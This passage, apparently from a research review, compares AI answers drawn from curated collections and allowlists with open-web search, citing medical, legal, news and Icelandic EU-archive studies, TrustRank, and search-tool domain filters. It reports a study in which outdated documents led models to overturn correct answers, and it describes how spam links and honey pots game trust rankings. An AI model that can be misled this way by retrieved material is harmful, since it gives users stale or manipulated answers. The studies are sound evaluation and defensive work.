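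The two studies may not contradict each other. Feng and colleagues point out that the real queries in the NYU study came from a hospital version of ChatGPT, while theirs came from OpenEvidence. In each study, the kind of tool that did best was the kind physicians had originally written the questions for. Doctors probably use the two kinds of tool for different problems. Adam Rodman, the other outside expert Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but uses a general model for tricky cases.

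Smaller tests fit that division fairly well. General models did best on a task that required a complete patient plan. Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, asked ChatGPT-5 Thinking, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed to plan treatment for 20 invented patients in August and September 2025. Seven specialists who didn't know which system was which ranked ChatGPT first in 135 of 140 ratings. Its answers averaged 927 words, against 322 for OpenEvidence. The extra length may have impressed the specialists as well as helping ChatGPT cover more of the case. The gap was still very large, with ChatGPT scoring above 4 out of 5 on every criterion and the other two scoring below 3.

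*Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three systems on diagnosis in August 2025, using descriptions of 60 patients, many with rare diseases. OpenEvidence named the right disease first in 35% of cases, ChatGPT in 27% and Prof. Valmed in 23%, but no system was significantly better than another.

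*Battle of the Bots*, a May 2025 study, compared 15 tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections drawn from guidelines. OpenEvidence shared the top places with Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant, and ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were close behind. A professional collection may therefore help with looking things up, but a general assistant could match it even there.

### Legal tools built on vetted databases

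Law seems ideal for curation because publishers have spent decades collecting and indexing court decisions. In 2023 and 2024, they advertised AI tools built on those collections as a way to prevent invented cases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that kind of claim in spring 2024 with 202 questions and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said, so the count includes more than invented cases. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on about a third.

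Ask Practical Law AI, from Westlaw's parent company Thomson Reuters, had the most carefully edited collection, with more than 90,000 documents that over 650 lawyers had written or selected. It hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, either refusing to answer or citing no sources. Its narrower collection is one likely reason for the incomplete answers, though the tools differed in other ways.

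All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, which Magesh and colleagues included for comparison. But GPT-4 had no access to documents, so the result supports retrieval over relying on the model's memory. The comparison did not test whether a vetted database is better than the open web.

A later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), did make that comparison. In July 2025, three legal AI products and ChatGPT with web search answered 200 questions from American law firms, and lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing where they came from. The legal products were 78% to 81% accurate, and ChatGPT was 80%. The legal products scored six points higher on average for the strength of the sources they cited. ChatGPT scored higher on sources only for questions that needed the latest information, probably because the legal products often don't search outside their own databases.

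The higher accuracy in 2025 doesn't show that the 2024 tools improved, because the products, questions and marking all differed. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* reported that the market leaders were missing from the benchmark. Companies took part voluntarily and could withdraw before publication, which probably made the legal products look better as a group. Even so, the three legal products that stayed in were no more accurate than a general model searching the web.

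### Errors that remain when the sources are sound

Even with an excellent collection, a system can pick the wrong document or misread the right one. In their earlier study, Masanneck and colleagues nearly eliminated bad sources as a cause of error by giving GPT-4o a corpus that held only the 13 guidelines the questions were based on. In this test, run in November 2024, GPT-4o was correct 87% of the time, up from 60% without any documents, but it was still wrong 4% of the time, down from 12%.

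**The search finds the wrong document.** A search program that matches similar text can retrieve passages that resemble the question but aren't relevant. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed. It returned a real case by a different judge, probably because the word "judge" appeared often in the text and the plaintiff's surname was Luther. In law, a passage can also match the question closely but come from a state whose rules don't apply. In the rheumatology test, Prof. Valmed often cited drug information sheets that seemed unrelated to the case. Retrieval is also less precise when a question doesn't use a guideline's vocabulary, which may be why GPT-4o got 92% of the factual questions right but only 82% of the questions about patients.

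**A reliable document can be out of date or describe something that is.** In a trial run before the main legal test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a different case that was still valid but described the old standard. Removing every overruled decision from the database would have left that case in. Doctors face the same difficulty when an AI system merges an old guideline with the one that replaced it.

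**The model misreads or changes what it found.** One of the neurology systems with retrieval found the right guideline but omitted that the recommended treatment was off-label, meaning regulators had not approved the drug for that use. Another answer included the comment that the guideline "looks good" but gave no advice.

This kind of error was common when the BBC tested AI assistants on news in December 2024 (Tech.co, 2025). The BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and, as Owen (2025) reports for Nieman Lab, asked them to use BBC articles as sources where possible. BBC journalists who knew the subjects reviewed the answers to 100 news questions and found significant problems in 51% of the answers, according to PPC Land. Of the answers that cited the BBC, 19% introduced factual errors, such as wrong dates or figures. The assistants also altered or made up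 13% of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles.

The BBC didn't test an allowlist, because the assistants could also use other sources. It also didn't ask them the same questions without giving them access to its site, so the figures can't show whether its articles helped. The BBC has an interest in how AI companies treat its work, too. But the altered quotations are hard to blame on poor sources, because the correct words were in the BBC's articles.

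In a larger test for the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries examined the same four assistants. They found significant problems in 45% of more than 3,000 answers, and major accuracy errors in 20%. Gemini had the highest rate of significant problems, 76%, mainly because of its sourcing. ASIS International reports that the rate for questions about BBC news had fallen from 51% to 37%, so the assistants had probably improved. Some of the remaining errors were outdated answers, like the one about PayPal's chief executive. For example, the German broadcaster DW found that an assistant named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him.

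**The model makes something up or accepts a mistake in the question.** Westlaw's tool described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. Ask Practical Law AI accepted a user's false assumption that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage, and added more false details. GPT-4o made up at least one reference in 14% of its answers even when given the guidelines, which is worse than citing a real source that it didn't use.

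### When does a restriction help?

Weaker models gain the most percentage points from a good list, as Sonar did, partly because they have more errors to remove. The allowlist eliminated similar shares of the answers that weren't fully correct (45% for Sonar, 39% for Sonar-Pro and 42% for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro). The eliminated errors differed more clearly in severity, since only Sonar gave noticeably fewer wrong answers. A developer who has to use a small model, to save money or keep patient data on a hospital's own computers, therefore has more reason to restrict its sources than one who can use the best model available. The Perplexity models date from early 2025, though, and much stronger models might not gain eight points.

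Restricting sources also works better on settled questions. If a guideline states how often to repeat a blood test, a system that finds that sentence has most of what it needs to answer correctly. A guideline can't do the same for a patient with three conditions, or for a rare disease with little published research. Some guideline advice is also poorly supported. In *Battle of the Bots*, most models failed to pick smoking as a risk factor for infection after a fracture, and chose more familiar conditions such as diabetes. The guideline's experts had agreed unanimously about smoking, but on weak evidence. An allowlist would have made that guideline easier to find and helped a system match the experts' opinion, whether or not that opinion was right.

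The most important condition is that a known authority covers the questions people will ask. The neurology figures give a rough estimate of the coverage needed. Suppose a restricted system answers no question correctly when its list lacks the answer, and open-web accuracy is the same for every kind of question. Sonar's list would then have to cover more than about 77% of questions to produce more correct answers than the open web, and the lists for the two stronger models more than about 91%.

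This estimate makes restriction look worse than it is, because a system may be able to answer some questions from its training, and because a system that declines a question, like the Icelandic service that Einarsson and colleagues tested, does less harm than one that answers it wrongly. But the more accurate a model already is on the open web, the fewer gaps its list can have if restriction is to improve its answers. An AAN list easily meets that standard for questions about AAN guidelines, but a general assistant, whose users may ask about anything, would need a different list for nearly every subject.

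## What does a curated collection cost in coverage and upkeep?

The neurologists in Düsseldorf knew that their two approved websites could answer their questions. Evrópuvefur, the University of Iceland's service on EU affairs, did not know whether its old articles would be enough when it prepared to reopen in 2026. Its experts had written them between 2011 and 2013, during Iceland's earlier attempt to join the European Union, and Icelanders were about to vote on whether to resume membership talks. Einarsson and colleagues measured how many questions about that debate the articles could still answer, and what the service would gain and lose by searching the web instead.

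### One set of questions, two sets of sources

The service had no recent questions from the public, so the researchers had an AI model write 287, based on speeches, media reports and fact-checked claims that esbvaktin.is had gathered. The questions covered policy, history, other countries' experience, common misconceptions, the positions in the debate and the vote itself. Google's Gemini models then answered each question twice, once from the archive of about 670 vetted articles and once from a web search.

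Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed the answers between May and early July. They marked each answer pass or fail on seven criteria, such as whether it addressed the question and was factually accurate, and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit. They made 551 evaluations of 449 answers.

The web answers addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations, compared with 48.5% for the archive answers. Reviewers saw both answers to 179 questions. Only the web answer addressed the question in 82 of these cases, and only the archive answer did in 8. When an archive answer failed, it usually said that the articles did not contain enough information.

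Einarsson and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the archive's age. Age is probably not the whole explanation, because the archive also failed to answer questions about historical context 55% of the time. Its 670 articles leave out much about the past as well as the present.

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they read and in 6% of the archive answers, but they applied different standards to the two. They could flag a web page only as untrustworthy or irrelevant, and an archive article only as outdated, because editors had already approved it. They could not have flagged an archive article for bias. The share of individual web citations flagged was also lower than 35%. Web answers cited almost six sources each, and reviewers flagged about 10% of all those citations.

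Reviewers most often objected that a source was partisan, that it was an opinion piece, or that the answer cited a second-hand report when the original was available. Some complaints were minor. One was about a link that failed only because of a stray slash at the end of the address, and another disputed the source's view of what the referendum meant. The researchers had asked reviewers to ignore the politics of an answer, but acknowledge that the reviewers' own views may have affected some judgements.

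Readers would have had trouble spotting the weak sources from the answers alone. Answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often as the others and did not read significantly worse. But reviewers considered 47% of them fit to publish with minor edits, compared with 81% of the others, so an editor judging an answer as a whole would catch part of the problem.

### The archive's lead among answered questions

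An answer that says "the articles don't cover this" fails several criteria, since it is hardly publishable. Einarsson and colleagues therefore compared the two versions again, using only evaluations of answers that addressed the question. This reversed most of the web's lead.

| Criterion | Archive, all | Web, all | Archive, answered only | Web, answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually accurate | 71% | 81% | 89% | 85% |
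| Publishable with minor edits | 52% | 67% | 87% | 72% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 85% | 79% | 92% | 81% |

Among answered questions, the archive had statistically significant leads on publishability, language and the relevance of its sources (78% against 65%). The four-point difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The archive's questions may also have been easier, because it answered mostly those that an expert had already written about, while the web search answered nearly everything.

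The links showed reviewers which version they were judging, so a student who trusted the university's own articles might have rated answers that linked to them more favorably. Only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer. Reviewers of those answers disagreed about factual accuracy 24% of the time, which is far more than the difference between the two versions.

### A list in the prompt, and a missing broadcaster

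Weak sources appeared in the web answers even though the prompt listed preferred sites. To measure the list's effect, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro the 287 questions twice more, once with the list and once without it. With the list, only 21% of citations went to listed domains, compared with 12% without it.

A citation outside the list could still be good. The researchers had deliberately left out the service's own articles, and the list also omitted RÚV, the public broadcaster, although it included an Irish fishing magazine. Nobody reviewed the citations, so the test measures how closely the model followed the list but gives little evidence of whether the sources improved.

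The researchers also measured the political leaning of the audiences of outlets that the web version cited. Using a 2024 national survey, they subtracted the share of each Icelandic news outlet's audience on the left from the share on the right. The country as a whole scores about zero. The 153 citations that matched a surveyed outlet averaged +0.17, and 57% of them went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster that openly opposes EU membership, appeared in 30 answers and drew 12 flags, more than any other outlet, while RÚV did not appear in any answers.

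These scores describe audiences, and an outlet with a right-leaning audience can publish a sound article. The business paper Viðskiptablaðið had an audience as far to the right as Útvarp Saga's, but none of its 11 appearances was flagged.

The tilt vanished in the prompt test. The average was −0.01 both with and without the list, and in both cases Útvarp Saga received 10 citations and RÚV 50. The model, questions and search tool were the same as before, but this time the model had to return its citations in a fixed format, and the runs took place a few days apart. Either change could have caused the difference.

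This instability is a drawback of open-web retrieval that a single audit can't reveal. An audit checks a system's sources in one configuration, and a change to the output format may invalidate the audit's result. If an archive excludes Útvarp Saga, a system that retrieves only from that archive can't retrieve it in any configuration.

### How harmful must a wrong answer be?

Whether the archive's caution makes up for its gaps depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer scores +1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −w. If w is 3, one wrong answer cancels out three correct ones. Using the accuracy rates for answered questions, the average scores per question are:

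Archive: 0.485 × (0.89 − 0.11w)

Web: 0.915 × (0.85 − 0.15w)

The first number in each line is the share of questions answered. If a wrong answer loses as much as a correct one gains (w = 1), the web scores 0.64 and the archive 0.38. The two tie at w ≈ 4.1. At w = 6, the archive still scores 0.11, but the web scores −0.05, which is worse than answering no questions at all. Above about w = 8.1, the archive also scores worse than answering none.

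The archive's advantage at high penalties depends heavily on the four-point accuracy gap, which may be due to chance. If both versions are 87% accurate, the scores become:

Archive: 0.485 × (0.87 − 0.13w)

Web: 0.915 × (0.87 − 0.13w)

The brackets are now identical, so the web version scores higher as long as they are positive, which holds up to a penalty of w ≈ 6.7. Above that, both versions lose points on average, and the archive scores higher only because it answers fewer questions. A system that answered nothing would score higher than either. So with equal accuracy, the archive is not the best of the three options at any penalty.

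The calculation is rough. It counts an answer with one wrong detail as completely wrong and every failure to address the question as a harmless abstention, although a few web answers failed because they answered a different question. It also ignores which sources an answer cites. A public service could lose trust by citing Útvarp Saga even for a true statement, which would be a reason to prefer the archive at a lower penalty.

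Better coverage would help the archive more than any of these adjustments. If the archive had answered 88% of the questions and kept its 89% accuracy, it would have beaten the web search at every penalty, including zero.

### How large does a collection need to be?

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, uses only guidance published on the government's website. It answers about that share of the questions within its scope (88%) and is 90% accurate, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The comparison with Iceland is loose because the 88% excludes questions that government guidance was never meant to cover, while the Icelandic researchers chose questions from the public debate whether or not the archive covered them.

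The Government Digital Service was also testing its own product. It judged answers strictly, counting one as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance. But a small outside test of tax questions, in LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot*, suggested lower accuracy. GOV.UK Chat's collection is also much bigger than Iceland's, with 80,000 pages of guidance according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

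Experiments on general knowledge also suggest that small collections leave out too much. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 639 million documents from filtered web pages, Wikipedia, books, academic papers and other sources. They tested it with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on five sets of exam-style questions.

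| What the model could search | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.3 |
| Wikipedia | 49.4 |
| Mathematics texts | 51.6 |
| All the sources together | 52.2 |
| All the sources, with better ranking and more passages | 55.1 |
| Google Search | 51.3 |

Wikipedia alone barely helped. The full collection reached 55.1, but only about half of its lead over Wikipedia came from having more sources. The rest came from better passage ranking and from giving the model ten passages instead of three.

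The result against Google is less impressive than it looks. Many of the pages Google found would not load, and the researchers filtered Google's results more strictly than their own collection to remove passages that overlapped with the test questions. With QwQ 32B, a stronger model, the two sources did about equally well.

Lyu and colleagues discarded about four-fifths of the web text they started with, so a collection can leave out most of the web and still be useful. But they used programs to filter the text, and the result had nearly a million times as many documents as the Icelandic archive, far more than any group of editors could read.

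Beyond a certain size, adding pages to a collection improves answers very little. In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) gave models between 22 million and 264 million web pages to search. On questions that people had typed into Google, a mid-sized model gave exactly the expected answer 28.5% of the time with the smallest collection and 34.4% with four times as many pages. Tripling that larger collection added only half a percentage point. The models used a similar share of the available answers at every size, so the extra pages helped mainly by containing answers that the smaller collection lacked.

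Older work also found large gains from larger collections. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), a model predicted test text much better when researchers replaced Wikipedia with a web collection about forty times as large. They attributed part of the gain from an even larger collection to leakage, meaning the collection contained some of the test text.

More pages can also be useless if the search program can't find the good ones. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) used a simple similarity search with a small model and found no benefit from a large web collection. Searching Wikipedia in the same way raised the model's score on specific knowledge from 46.9 to 49.2. A small, clean collection may therefore be the better choice with a weak search program, and a large one with a good ranker.

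None of these experiments included questions about current events in a small country, and they don't establish how many articles Evrópuvefur would need. Its subject is far narrower than "general knowledge", so it would probably need only thousands of good articles instead of millions, though somebody would still have to write them.

### Keeping the collection current

The Icelandic reviewers edited 103 answers and marked them ready for publication. On 29 August, 52.8% of voters opposed resuming EU accession negotiations, according to *Iceland voters reject EU accession talks* (Ford, Martin and Crellin, 2026). Any of the 103 answers that described the vote as still to come went out of date within four months of its review.

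Medical guidance goes out of date more slowly. Oerbekke et al. (2024) cite estimates that 8% of the recommendations in clinical guidelines, and 15% of systematic reviews, may be out of date within a year of publication. If the 8% rate held every year, about a third of the guideline recommendations in a collection that nobody updated would be out of date after five years.

Even a small change can take a lot of work when the same fact appears on many pages. On GOV.UK, content designers had to find and correct each pension or benefit rate by hand, and colleagues then checked the changes. According to *Making government content smarter* (2025), by dxw, a digital agency that works on the site, the yearly increases in these rates alone led to about 200 support requests a year. The agency has been working on a system that stores each fact once and inserts it wherever it belongs. This reduces the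 copying, but someone still has to notice that the fact has changed.

The Icelandic study gives a rough idea of what checking might cost. Its reviewers earned about €10.45 for each answer, or some €5,800 for all 551 evaluations. If checking an article cost the same, one pass through Evrópuvefur's 670 articles would cost about €7,000, and one pass through 80,000 pages of government guidance about €840,000. Neither figure includes rewriting. DMOZ relied on unpaid volunteers, but they still fell behind on rechecking.

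A collection that nobody checks can be worse than no collection. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gathered 317 cases in which official medical, legal, software or platform guidance had changed. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end *Chevron* deference, the forty-year-old rule that courts should generally defer to federal agencies' reading of unclear laws. They first asked models about each change without any documents. When a model answered correctly, they asked again with a document that supported the outdated answer.

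The old document led a Llama model to change 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model to change 37%. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Stronger models were also affected, and GPT-5.5 changed 74 of the 83 medical answers it had previously got right.

These rates are probably higher than users of a web-searching system would see, because the models received one old document and no newer one to contradict it. But a model that searches a neglected archive is in much the same position. Curated services also tend to give the instruction that made the results worse. Evrópuvefur's prompt instructs the model to base its answers on the articles, and GOV.UK Chat's to use only the government's guidance. These instructions are sensible while the documents are current, and models followed up-to-date documents in at least 97% of Ahmed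 and colleagues' trials. But when a document is out of date, following the same instructions leads the model to repeat its errors.

Adding dates helped only modestly. In a further test on 50 of the cases, the researchers kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model was meant to be answering. Models rarely worked out from this that the advice had expired. Once the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama's 70-billion-parameter model in at least 47.

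A program can copy a publication date from the page, but to record an expiry date, someone has to know that a new ruling or guideline has replaced the old one. Ranking newer documents higher takes less work and is a partial solution. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, it reduced the share of overturned answers by between 4.6 and 10 percentage points, provided the dates were accurate. GOV.UK Chat does something similar. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), its staff reviewed every type of document on the site and gave each type a weight, so that more current and relevant pages rank higher.

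A service that expands its archive may also have to replace its search program. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) tested search methods on up to 511,959 company documents and found that the best method changed once the collection reached about 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). Above that size, BM25, an established formula that matches words, performed best. Evrópuvefur's 670 articles would reach that size only if they averaged almost 15,000 tokens each.

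Some subjects don't need constant attention. *Still Fresh?* (2026) took 203 technical questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, and looked for the answers in a later copy of the relevant code and documentation. It found supporting documents for all but one question, often because a function that had disappeared from one project survived in another. The questions remained answerable, but the study used newly collected documents, so the result doesn't show that the old copy was still correct.

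An allowlist of websites takes less work to maintain than a stored collection, because the publishers update the pages. The list's owner still has to watch for sites that close, change hands or stop updating, and can't correct an outdated page on someone else's site. In the neurology experiment, the allowlist had two entries, both of which the American Academy of Neurology already maintained for its own members and readers.

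## How can a curated list be combined with an automatic ranker?

A short list of approved sites is easy to maintain but leaves out most of the web. A ranking program covers the web, but spammers learn to manipulate its results. In the early 2000s, search researchers tried to combine the strengths of both by having people approve a few sites and using a program to identify others that deserved trust. Developers of AI systems now face the same choice, usually with cruder tools.

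### How TrustRank works

In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) observed that people who make good pages seldom link to spam. If an expert has approved a site, the sites it links to are therefore probably good, and so, with less confidence, are the sites that those link to. Spammers often link to good pages too, so a page's outgoing links don't show that the page is honest.

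The approved sites form a seed set, a small group from which a program extends trust to others. A good seed should lead to many other pages, so the program first finds candidates by reversing every link on the web and computing PageRank. With the links reversed, a page scores highly if it originally linked to many pages that in turn linked to many more.

An expert then examines the candidates at the top of that ranking and rejects any that are spam. The ones that pass become the seeds, and the program spreads trust from them with a small change to PageRank's formula:

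t = αTt + (1−α)d

Here t is the list of trust scores, and T and α mean the same as in PageRank. PageRank's last term gives every page the same small amount, but d divides the total equally among the seeds and is zero for every other page. When the random surfer gets bored, he therefore restarts at an approved page, as Brin and Page had suggested. The program starts with t equal to d and applies the formula repeatedly.

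Trust weakens with distance from the seeds, because each page passes on only 85% of its score and splits that among the pages it links to. Gyöngyi and colleagues justified the split by arguing that someone who links to hundreds of pages has probably chosen each one less carefully than someone who links to three.

### From 178 seeds to 31 million sites

Gyöngyi and colleagues tried the method on everything the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003, several billion pages that they grouped into 31 million sites. They took the 25,000 best candidates from the reversed ranking and found a lot of spam near the top. Some spammers had copied all of DMOZ onto their own sites, which made those sites look like excellent collections of links. The team kept only the sites listed in a major web directory, about 7,900, so the directories' editors had already done much of the vetting.

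The team checked the first 1,250 of these sites by hand and kept 178. Each seed had to be free of spam and controlled by an identifiable institution, such as a government body, a university or a company. The second rule was meant to make the list last, since sites controlled by such institutions are less likely to deteriorate.

To test the scores, the researchers sorted all the sites by PageRank and split the list into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score. The top group had 86 sites and the bottom one had 5 million. They drew 50 sites from each group and could use 748 of the 1,000. Of those 748, 135 were spam. Almost 20% of the sites in PageRank's second group were spam, as were about half in the ninth and tenth. When the researchers sorted the sites by TrustRank into groups of the same sizes, the top five groups had virtually no spam. Spam sites from PageRank's second group fell by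 seven groups on average under TrustRank, while good sites mostly stayed in place.

TrustRank performed much worse lower in the ranking. Keeping only the top ten groups would have raised the share of good sites in the sample from 82% to 86%, but it would have discarded 45% of the good ones. More than 13 million sites scored zero, however good they were, because they had no incoming links. The method is a reasonable way to clean up the top of a ranking, but a low score is weak evidence against a site.

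TrustRank's trust scores detected spam poorly in a later test. Fercoq (2012), in *PageRank optimization applied to spam detection*, applied them to a standard collection of web pages from 2007 and flagged every page that scored below a cut-off. When the cut-off was high enough to catch 80% of the spam, 70% of the flagged pages were honest. With Fercoq's own method, which also used known spam pages as seeds and could disregard suspicious links, only 13% of the flagged pages were honest.

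The AltaVista results also depend heavily on one person's judgment, because Gyöngyi graded the test sites himself. Search companies' own experts had no time to help, so he tried to apply the standards he had seen them use at work. He set aside 43 sites that he couldn't assess, mainly East Asian ones without an English translation, so the test shows little about how well TrustRank worked on such sites.

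### One bad link

Suppose a web has four pages. S is an approved seed and A is an honest page, and they link only to each other. X and Y are spam pages that also link only to each other. PageRank gives all four pages a score of 0.25, so it doesn't distinguish the honest pair from the spam pair.

With TrustRank, every restart goes to S. If α is 0.85, then:

S = 0.85A + 0.15

A = 0.85S

The solution is about 0.54 for S and 0.46 for A. X and Y score zero because they are not seeds and no trusted page links to them. If the spammer added a million more pages to the pair, they would all score zero too.

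Now suppose the spammer gets a link to X onto page A, perhaps by posting a comment there. A's vote is now split between S and X:

S = 0.425A + 0.15

A = 0.85S

X = 0.425A + 0.85Y

Y = 0.85X

| Page | PageRank, before the bad link | TrustRank, before | TrustRank, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (approved seed) | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| A (honest page) | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| X (spam) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.31 |
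| Y (spam) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.26 |

The spam pages now hold 57% of the trust, and X outranks the page that the expert approved. The link from A gives X only 0.085 in each round of the calculation, but X and Y pass their scores back and forth, losing only 15% each time, so the small amounts add up. Half of what A passes on goes to X, and neither spam page links back to S or A.

One link can do this because the formula uses only links. It doesn't account for what is on X, or whether A's owner chose the link or even knows it exists. The expert's approval still helps, since ordinary PageRank would give the spam pages 81% of the total with the same bad link, but X comes first under both methods.

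Real pages usually have more than two links, so a single bad link carries less of the page's vote. If A had a hundred links, X would get a hundredth of its vote. A spammer would then need many bad links, and Gyöngyi and colleagues describe ways to get them. Spammers can post links on unmoderated message boards. They can also set up a honey pot, a spam site that offers something useful, such as a copy of the Unix manuals, so that honest people will link to it. Hidden links on the honey pot then pass the trust on to the spammer's other pages.

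### Using directories as seeds

A few hundred seeds can't represent every subject equally. Wu, Goel and Davison showed in *Topical TrustRank* that the method favours subjects with many seeds. A page's trust score is an average of the scores it would get from each subject's seeds alone, with each subject weighted by its number of seeds. If 90 seeds are about sport and 10 about image processing, sport counts nine times as much. A spam page whose owner has tricked a sports site into linking to it can then outrank a good page on image processing.

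Wu and colleagues took their seeds from DMOZ and a Swiss directory, calculated a separate trust score for each subject, and added the scores so that every subject counted equally. Their best version cut spam among the top-ranked sites by as much as 43.1% compared with ordinary TrustRank. They warned that a directory's listings can include spam or lapsed domains that a spammer has bought. A corrupted seed is worse than a bad link because the spammer receives trust directly at every restart.

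In *Topic-Sensitive PageRank*, which preceded TrustRank, Haveliwala (2002) used DMOZ to judge pages' relevance instead of their honesty. He calculated a set of PageRank scores for each of DMOZ's 16 top-level categories, with the surfer restarting only at pages in that category. When someone searched, a program compared the query with the words on each category's pages and blended the 16 scores accordingly. If the user had highlighted the word "architecture" in a document, the blend would depend on whether the document was about computer chips or buildings. The choice of seeds greatly affected the results, with the top 20 pages overlapping by only 18% on average even for the most similar pair of categories.

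Haveliwala chose DMOZ partly because thousands of volunteers had compiled it, which he thought made it harder for any one party to influence. That is true of the whole directory, but an individual editor could still favour sites within a small category.

Hilltop went further and had a program choose the experts. Bharat and Mihaila's *When Experts Agree* defines an "expert" as a page that links to several unaffiliated sites on a topic, such as an enthusiast's list of chess resources. Bharat and Mihaila set the minimum at about five sites, and their program found 2.5 million such pages among roughly 140 million in AltaVista's April 1999 index.

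For each query, Hilltop picked the 200 expert pages whose titles, headings and link texts matched best, and then looked at where they linked. A page could appear in the results only if at least two of these experts linked to it, and the two experts and the page had to belong to three unrelated organisations. The program treated ibm.com and ibm.co.mx as related, for example, because both names contain "ibm". If Hilltop couldn't find enough experts, it returned no results.

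This strictness did little harm to results on popular subjects. In August 1999, volunteers named organisations whose home pages they wanted to find, and Hilltop put the right page first 87% of the time. The best of the three commercial engines tested, which included Google, did so 80% of the time. On 25 broad queries, such as "chess" and "Las Vegas", 77% of Hilltop's top ten results were relevant, compared with 79% for the best commercial engine. The test didn't cover obscure subjects, for which Hilltop would often have returned no results.

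### Domain filters in AI search

TrustRank and Hilltop both let unlisted sites into the results through links from trusted pages. The domain filter, the usual control in AI search tools, provides no such route. Suppose a hospital pharmacist runs a small website with the best explanation of which tablets people can safely crush. If a developer restricts a medical chatbot to a list of approved domains that omits hers, the chatbot can't retrieve her page, however many hospitals link to it.

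Most of the large AI companies offer developers such filters, with very different limits. As of November 2026, the web search tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the maker of Grok) accepted both allowlists and blocklists, as did the search tool for agents described in Google Cloud's *Google Search tool*. *Server tools* sets out Anthropic's rules.

| Search tool | Most domains on an allowlist | Most domains on a blocklist |
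|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100 | 100 |
| Anthropic | No set number, but a very long list can make a search fail | The same |
| Google Cloud, tool for agents | 20 | 2,000 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 |

Despite its name, Google's "preferred domains" setting is an allowlist that restricts results to the listed domains. Developers who ground Gemini directly in Google Search can exclude domains, according to Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search*. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Exa web search* describes an option that uses another company's search engine and accepts both allowlists and blocklists.

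The limits rule out some uses. The neurology experiment needed only two domains, which every tool would allow. A blocklist of the Pravda network's roughly 150 sites would fit in Google's tool for agents but exceed OpenAI's limit, unless enough of the sites shared a domain. Blocking only five domains gives hardly any protection on the open web.

Some filters can also approve part of a website. Claude's search tool accepts entries such as example.com/blog, so a developer could include a newspaper's reporting and leave out its sponsored articles if the paper keeps them in separate sections. But Anthropic's companion tool for opening pages never matches an entry with a path, so a developer who wants Claude to read the full articles has to approve the entire site for that tool.

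A filter can also leave the model with no pages to read. If a Claude search succeeds but finds no matching page, the tool returns an empty list rather than an error, according to Anthropic's web search guide. A careful developer would tell the model whether to report that nothing was found or answer from its training.

A blocklist instead admits any site that isn't on it, so the pharmacist's page gets through, but so does a spam site that went up this morning. Blocked sites may sometimes get through too, though the evidence is slight. *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes one user's report that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests with gpt-5.4-mini. Another poster couldn't reproduce the fault, and the first user didn't see it again in two or three later runs. It may have been a temporary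 bug or a mistake in the user's setup. Developers can check for themselves, since OpenAI's tool can list every page the model consulted.

### A curated corpus with the web as a backup

A system can also search a vetted collection first and turn to the web only if the collection has no adequate answer. In the Icelandic study, this approach would have answered at most eight more of 179 questions than the web search alone. The greater benefit would have been in quality, because about half the answers could have come from the vetted archive, and reviewers found those more publishable.

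That estimate assumes the system always knows when to switch, which is the hard part. Models often answer from documents that don't contain enough information, and in those cases the web search would never start. An outdated article is especially likely to cause this. Someone who asks about Iceland's relations with the EU in 2026 might get a complete and well-written answer based on a 2012 article, with no sign that anything is missing. It is less serious if the search program overlooks the right article, because the system then searches the web for something it already had.

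If the collection has nothing about crushing tablets, the system searches the web and may find the pharmacist's page, but it probably won't search the web if the collection has one mediocre paragraph on the subject.

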